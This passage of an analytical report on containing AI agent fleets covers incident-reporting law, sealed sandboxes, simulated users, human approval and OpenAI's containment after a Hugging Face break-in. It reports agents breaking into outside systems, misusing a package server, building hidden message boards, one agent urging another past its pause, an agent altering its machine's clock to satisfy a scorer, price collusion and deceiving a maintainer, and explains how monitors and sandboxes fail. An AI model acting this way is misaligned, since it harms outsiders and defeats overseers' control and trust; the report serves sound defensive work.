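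Six people can't read a fleet's records any better than the developer's own staff can, but they could examine a list of past alerts and ask why a run continued after each one. In late June, doing that would have been more useful than adding another monitor.

### What companies have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours.

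The California and New York laws cover unreleased models as well as released ones, so an incident during an internal test can count. But the definition of an incident is narrow. In California, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. New York's amended law largely follows California's definitions.

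California also counts a case in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this reveals a materially higher catastrophic risk. No one has to be hurt, but the law excludes behaviour during a test designed to bring it out. The July test measured hacking skill, so that exclusion might not apply. However, the deception that Wijk and colleagues found was mostly agents trying to fool an automatic scorer, and it isn't clear that this counts as deceiving the developer. The break-in at Hugging Face, probably the most serious incident of its kind so far, may therefore fall outside both laws.

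Shorter deadlines would not have made much difference in this case. OpenAI recognised its agents' role on July 20 and went public on July 21, before the deadlines counted from that recognition would have passed in New York (July 23) or California (August 4). If New York's deadline had been counted from the June 27 alert, it would have fallen on June 30, well before the break-in, but OpenAI did not then think it had a serious incident to report.

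California also keeps these reports out of its public records. Even if the law had required OpenAI to report the German wiki incident, which the company kept quiet about for weeks, the owners of other affected websites might not have heard about it. A duty to notify the people whose systems the agents had entered or altered would have helped those owners more.

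## How much exploration can be done without live access

Overseers have fewer problems to catch when agents can't reach outsiders. If a developer's agents can find most of what she is looking for in a sealed environment, she has little reason to accept the risks of live access while she is still exploring. How much they can find there depends on the task, and mathematics is among the easiest cases.

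### A thousand agents with no internet access

Martin describes such a fleet in detail. In an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2026, 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. The agents had to write theirs in Lean.

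Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove: the theorem and 59 milestones toward it. They also got a one-sentence sketch of the standard route, the definitions they needed and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof. One agent led the team and assigned work to the other 999. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes, and they submitted finished proofs to a common code store, where a scorer checked them. No researcher steered the work, although the software sent the lead agent 19 automatic reminders of how much time remained.

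Each agent had its own sandbox on a small virtual machine, with no internet access. Its only outside connection was to a gateway, a program that passed requests to the language model, the database and the code store. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed all the actions offline. Using separate machines also avoided the shortages of memory, disk space or processing power that forced Anthropic to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs when agents shared a single machine.

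Several layers are better than one because an agent has to get past all of them. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents makes one attempt to get out, the sandbox fails to stop 1 in 1,000 attempts, and the classifier blocks 95% of attempts beforehand. The classifier then lowers the chance that at least one agent gets out from 63% to about 5%. But this assumes the two layers fail independently. If the attempts that can beat the sandbox also look harmless to the classifier, the classifier reduces the risk very little.

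Anthropic had already produced one proof of the theorem that summer. Its paper *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days in August, after several failed attempts in which they lost track of the project. They succeeded once they started using Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which others.

| | First proof, published in September | Second proof, published in November |
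|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text the models wrote | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | A lead agent and a general-purpose database |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional instructions about priorities | None |

The second run was about nine times as fast, partly because it had more agents, but it also used a newer model and started with milestones and results from the first proof. Anthropic calls it a toy experiment. It is good evidence that a sealed fleet can carry out a long and complicated project, but weaker evidence that it can discover something new. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, the first proof follows an account of Wiles's argument that three mathematicians published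 in 1995.

### Why a proof fits in a sandbox

Writing a proof suits sandboxed agents partly because everything they need can be put in the sandbox. Lean and its main library of known mathematics are ordinary files, which Anthropic installed in every sandbox. The agents didn't have to consult a website or persuade anyone.

A computer can also check the finished proof after the fleet has stopped. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that, for the first proof, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, and that the result passed two independent checkers outside Lean. The extra checks are worthwhile because Lean itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, now fixed, that made Lean accept a very short false proof of the same theorem. A checker that other programmers wrote separately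 is unlikely to have the same bug.

Sealing a sandbox that lacks something essential can make matters worse. OpenAI's agents first misused the company's package server in May 2026, when their tasks required files they couldn't reach. Developers should therefore check that their agents can finish each task with what they have, and give them an acceptable way to report that they can't.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tests how often Claude models leave a sandbox that has a weakness. The models were given routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside would have helped with the task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut this by up to 96%. Even if the rate fell from 20% to 0.8%, about eight agents in a fleet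 of 1,000 would reach outside under similar conditions. Clear rules take little effort to write and are worth having, but the developer still needs a sandbox without weaknesses.

### Web research on saved pages

Research agents mostly use the internet to read, so a developer can save copies of the pages a task is likely to require and let the agents search those instead. The copies stay the same between runs, which makes results easier to compare. They also reduce the load on other people's servers. If 1,000 agents each read 200 live pages, they make 200,000 requests, but if most of those requests are for the same 5,000 pages, the developer can fetch each of those pages just once.

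The main weakness of saved copies is missing pages. If a task needs ten pages and the collection has a 95% chance of containing each one, it will have all ten only about 60% of the time. At 99% per page, that rises to about 90%. An agent without the page it needs is in much the same position as OpenAI's agents were in May. Saved copies are also no use for questions about today's news.

Imitation websites can also lack features that a task requires. During training, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post with a particular update time on a social media site that ran only on the company's own machines. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent took control of its machine and changed the time that way. The scorer accepted the result, which may have taught the model to do similar things again.

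A developer can fill gaps by letting agents read live pages through a filter. Since July, OpenAI has allowed high-risk runs to use only a cached web service, and only for work that needs it. Other research runs can fetch live pages through the service if the company approves each case. But "read-only" access has failed before, most visibly on the German wiki. In late May, other OpenAI agents with access through the company's web cache used login details they had found online to create a repository on Hugging Face.

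In a stricter design, agents would only request pages. The developer's own program would fetch them from a list of approved sites and add them to the collection, so no agent would contact a website directly. This would be slower, and agents could not follow leads to unlisted sites. For most research tasks, these drawbacks seem acceptable while the developer is still learning what her agents do.

### Simulated users and willing volunteers

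Agents that deal with people can practise on simulated users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) describes four environments in which agents did everyday tasks for simulated users and had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

Some of the agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. A developer would want to discover these failures before releasing her agents to the public, and here they affected no real people. The researchers could also test fixes. Blocking agents from placing a group order until they had read their messages rescued more of the failed orders than running them again did.

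Simulated users can reveal serious misconduct. When the UK AI Security Institute later simulated its July test, the simulation also produced attacks, so a similar one beforehand might have warned the institute. However, the researchers already knew what to look for when they built the later simulation, an advantage that a developer who has not yet had an incident lacks.

A simulated user may also be more patient and less inventive than a person. Researchers manipulated the six OpenClaw agents by lying, switching between chat channels and rewording requests. A developer can get much of this realism by recruiting volunteers who know they are taking part in a test. Volunteers are slower and more expensive than simulations, but they have agreed to take part, unlike the maintainer whom the institute's agent deceived.

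### Trading with imaginary money

Market prices are easy to record, so a trading agent can practise on past data or follow live prices while it trades with imaginary money. These tests leave out the market's reaction to the agent's trades. Suppose an agent in a test buys 10,000 shares at a recorded price of $50 and makes a profit of 0.5%, or $2,500. If a real order of that size had raised the average purchase price by 1%, the shares would have cost an extra $5,000, and the agent would have lost $2,500.

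With a large fleet, a developer can easily mistake luck for skill when picking the best agent. Suppose 1,000 trading agents have no skill, and their yearly returns average zero with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The best of them will show a gain of about 32% by luck. A developer who gives that agent real money should expect to gain nothing. She can guard against this without live access by testing the agent on another year of prices that none of the agents has seen.

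A simulated market, where other agents respond to each order, can supply some of the missing reactions. Anthropic found that its selling agents colluded on prices in a market like this, where no real buyers were overcharged. But a simulation can't reliably predict how much a particular order will move a real price. Small real trades with a strict spending limit are the natural next step, but they barely move the market, so they provide little evidence about the effects of large trades.

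### Human approval before anything leaves

Some tasks eventually require an email, a purchase or a published program. The developer can let the agents prepare these in the sandbox and have a person approve each one before it goes out.

Suppose 1,000 agents each propose five outward actions. At two minutes per action, a person would need about 167 hours to review all 5,000. But a developer who expects most runs to fail has no reason to carry out the actions those runs propose, so the agents can explore in private and a person can review only the successful runs. If the scorer accepts ten runs, only 50 actions need approval, which takes less than two hours. This works well when an agent can finish most of its work before its first outward action. It is much less useful for a negotiation, where each message depends on the reply to the previous one.

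The approval has to come from a person, through a channel that agents can't write to. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent recognised that running its code on the company's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. According to OpenAI, another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The person also has to see the full content of an action rather than just a summary. "Submit an improvement to an open-source project" sounds harmless, and it would have been a fair summary of what the agent in the UK test appeared to be doing.

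### Realism against scale

More realistic tests usually cost more per run, so a fixed budget covers fewer of them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, notes this trade-off and suggests using smaller models as stand-ins for the most advanced ones. It also asks for ways to tell when simulation results apply to real use, and for environments based on records of real use.

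Suppose a developer has $10,000, a run with a simulated user costs $1, and a run with a paid volunteer costs $50. She can afford either 10,000 simulated runs or 200 with volunteers. If no run fails, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.03% with simulated users and 1.5% with volunteers.

The 0.03% limit applies only to failures that simulated users trigger. If they trigger one in ten of the failures that real people would, the upper limit on the failure rate in real use is 0.3%, still lower than the 1.5% from volunteers. The two limits are equal if simulated users trigger one in 50. But if simulated users never trigger a certain kind of failure, such as the agent falling for a new trick, even a million simulated runs provide no evidence about it. The developer would do best to spend most of the money on simulated runs and keep some for volunteers, who can also reveal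 what the simulation lacks.

### OpenAI's containment after July 2026

Before July, OpenAI's sandboxes were not fully sealed, because many runs needed software packages or web pages and the company let them get these through shared services. When it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, it blocked all outbound network access from its research sandboxes, required a virtual machine for each workload, and cut off access to the package server, which it later removed from the sandbox system. By July 25 it had also stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

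OpenAI then began restoring access one workload at a time, with conditions on networks, prompts, monitoring and review. Even lower-risk hacking tests did not restart automatically. Under the new design, high-risk code has to run in a virtual machine behind two layers of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines. Further controls should prevent agents from changing their own network limits. OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to test these barriers regularly.

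In its first statement about the break-in, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said its strict controls came "at the cost of research velocity". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail on August 18. The company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and a significant number of workloads were waiting to move to the new environments. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

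Sealing the sandboxes caused only some of those problems. OpenAI slowed down partly because its next model, Astra, seemed to have dangerous hacking abilities, and it had to rebuild its systems in a hurry while research waited. A company that sealed its sandboxes from the start would avoid much of that disruption. The delay was also bearable, since Gray Swan was already publishing test results for GPT-6.2 Astra by the start of December.

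Monitoring permanently increases the compute each run needs, but it prevents few successes. If it adds 20% per run, a developer with a fixed compute budget can do 250 runs instead of 300. If each run has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success falls from 95% to 92%.

### Sealing the whole fleet

Separate sandboxes did not stop agents at OpenAI from communicating, because the agents shared a package server and many used the same login for it. Agents used that login to build their first message board, without needing to exploit any flaw. OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs in early July, but agents built a second message board because they could all still reach the server.

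The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members and have dangerous abilities that none of them has alone. Testing one agent in one sandbox will not reveal a weakness that appears only when hundreds of agents can use the same server. The developer has to draw the boundary around all the runs and everything they share, including storage, login details and the software that launches the runs.

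GitLab (2026), which makes software development tools, advises treating any internal service that untrusted programs can reach as if it were open to the internet. A server that supplies packages should be able to contact only the sites those packages come from. GitLab also notes that such a server's normal traffic is monotonous, with short connections and small downloads, so unusual activity should be easy to spot.

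A developer can seal off a whole fleet and still let its agents communicate with one another. The agents in the Fermat experiment shared a database and a code store because they had to cooperate, and the gateway controlled what the whole team could reach. In a capability test, where each score should reflect one agent's ability, the developer needs to separate the runs as well. A shared gateway also concentrates risk, because if one of the 1,000 agents had found a flaw in it, that agent could have used the database to tell the others.

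Each fleet also has to be isolated from earlier ones, because OpenAI's agents could use what earlier agents had left on the package server. Agents had also replaced a stored component that later tests could have loaded, though OpenAI found no evidence that any of them did. A developer can prevent both problems by giving each fleet fresh storage and new login details.

### Conditions for widening access

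Some developers will still want live access after learning what they can in a sandbox. The incidents of 2026 suggest conditions for granting it gradually, and OpenAI and Anthropic already use several of them.

| Condition | Status |
|---|---|
| Block all outside access at first and restore it one workload at a time | In use at OpenAI |
| Run agents in separate virtual machines | In use at OpenAI and in Anthropic's Fermat experiment |
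| Check risky actions before they run | In use in the Fermat experiment and in products of both companies |
| Pause if staff can't rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes | In use at OpenAI |
| Stop a test automatically if nobody answers an alert | OpenAI is building this |
| Limit the whole fleet's spending and requests | Proposed |
| Name one person who is responsible for the fleet | Proposed |
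| Give outsiders a contact who can stop it | Proposed |

A developer could widen access in steps, starting with saved pages and simulated users, then filtered reading of live pages, then actions towards volunteers and test accounts, and finally outward actions that a person approves one by one. Before each step, she could complete three clean runs for every run she plans next, which by the 3/*n* rule should keep the expected number of failures to about one. But this holds only if the new runs resemble the old ones, and wider access makes them different. Each step should therefore begin with a small fleet, however good the earlier record is. If an agent takes an outward action that nobody approved, the developer could return the whole fleet to saved pages and simulated users until she knows how it happened.

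Limits on spending and requests have to apply to the whole fleet. If each of 1,000 agents may send a website one request every ten seconds, together they can send 100 per second. A limit of $50 per agent allows $50,000 of purchases. The gateway can enforce a combined request limit for each website and a combined spending limit, which also caps the damage from mistakes that all the agents make at once.

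Outsiders need a contact address where they can report problems. If they'd had one, the German wiki's moderator could have complained on June 2, almost three weeks before the agents stopped. The gateway should attach the address to everything the agents send out, because an agent breaking the rules can't be relied on to identify itself. OpenAI has said that it notifies the owners of affected services directly, but this helps only the owners it knows about.

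The contact is useful only if complaints reach someone with the authority to stop the fleet. On June 27, a named person accountable for the fleet's effect on outsiders would have had a stronger reason than OpenAI's on-call staff to stop the run and find out what the agents were doing.
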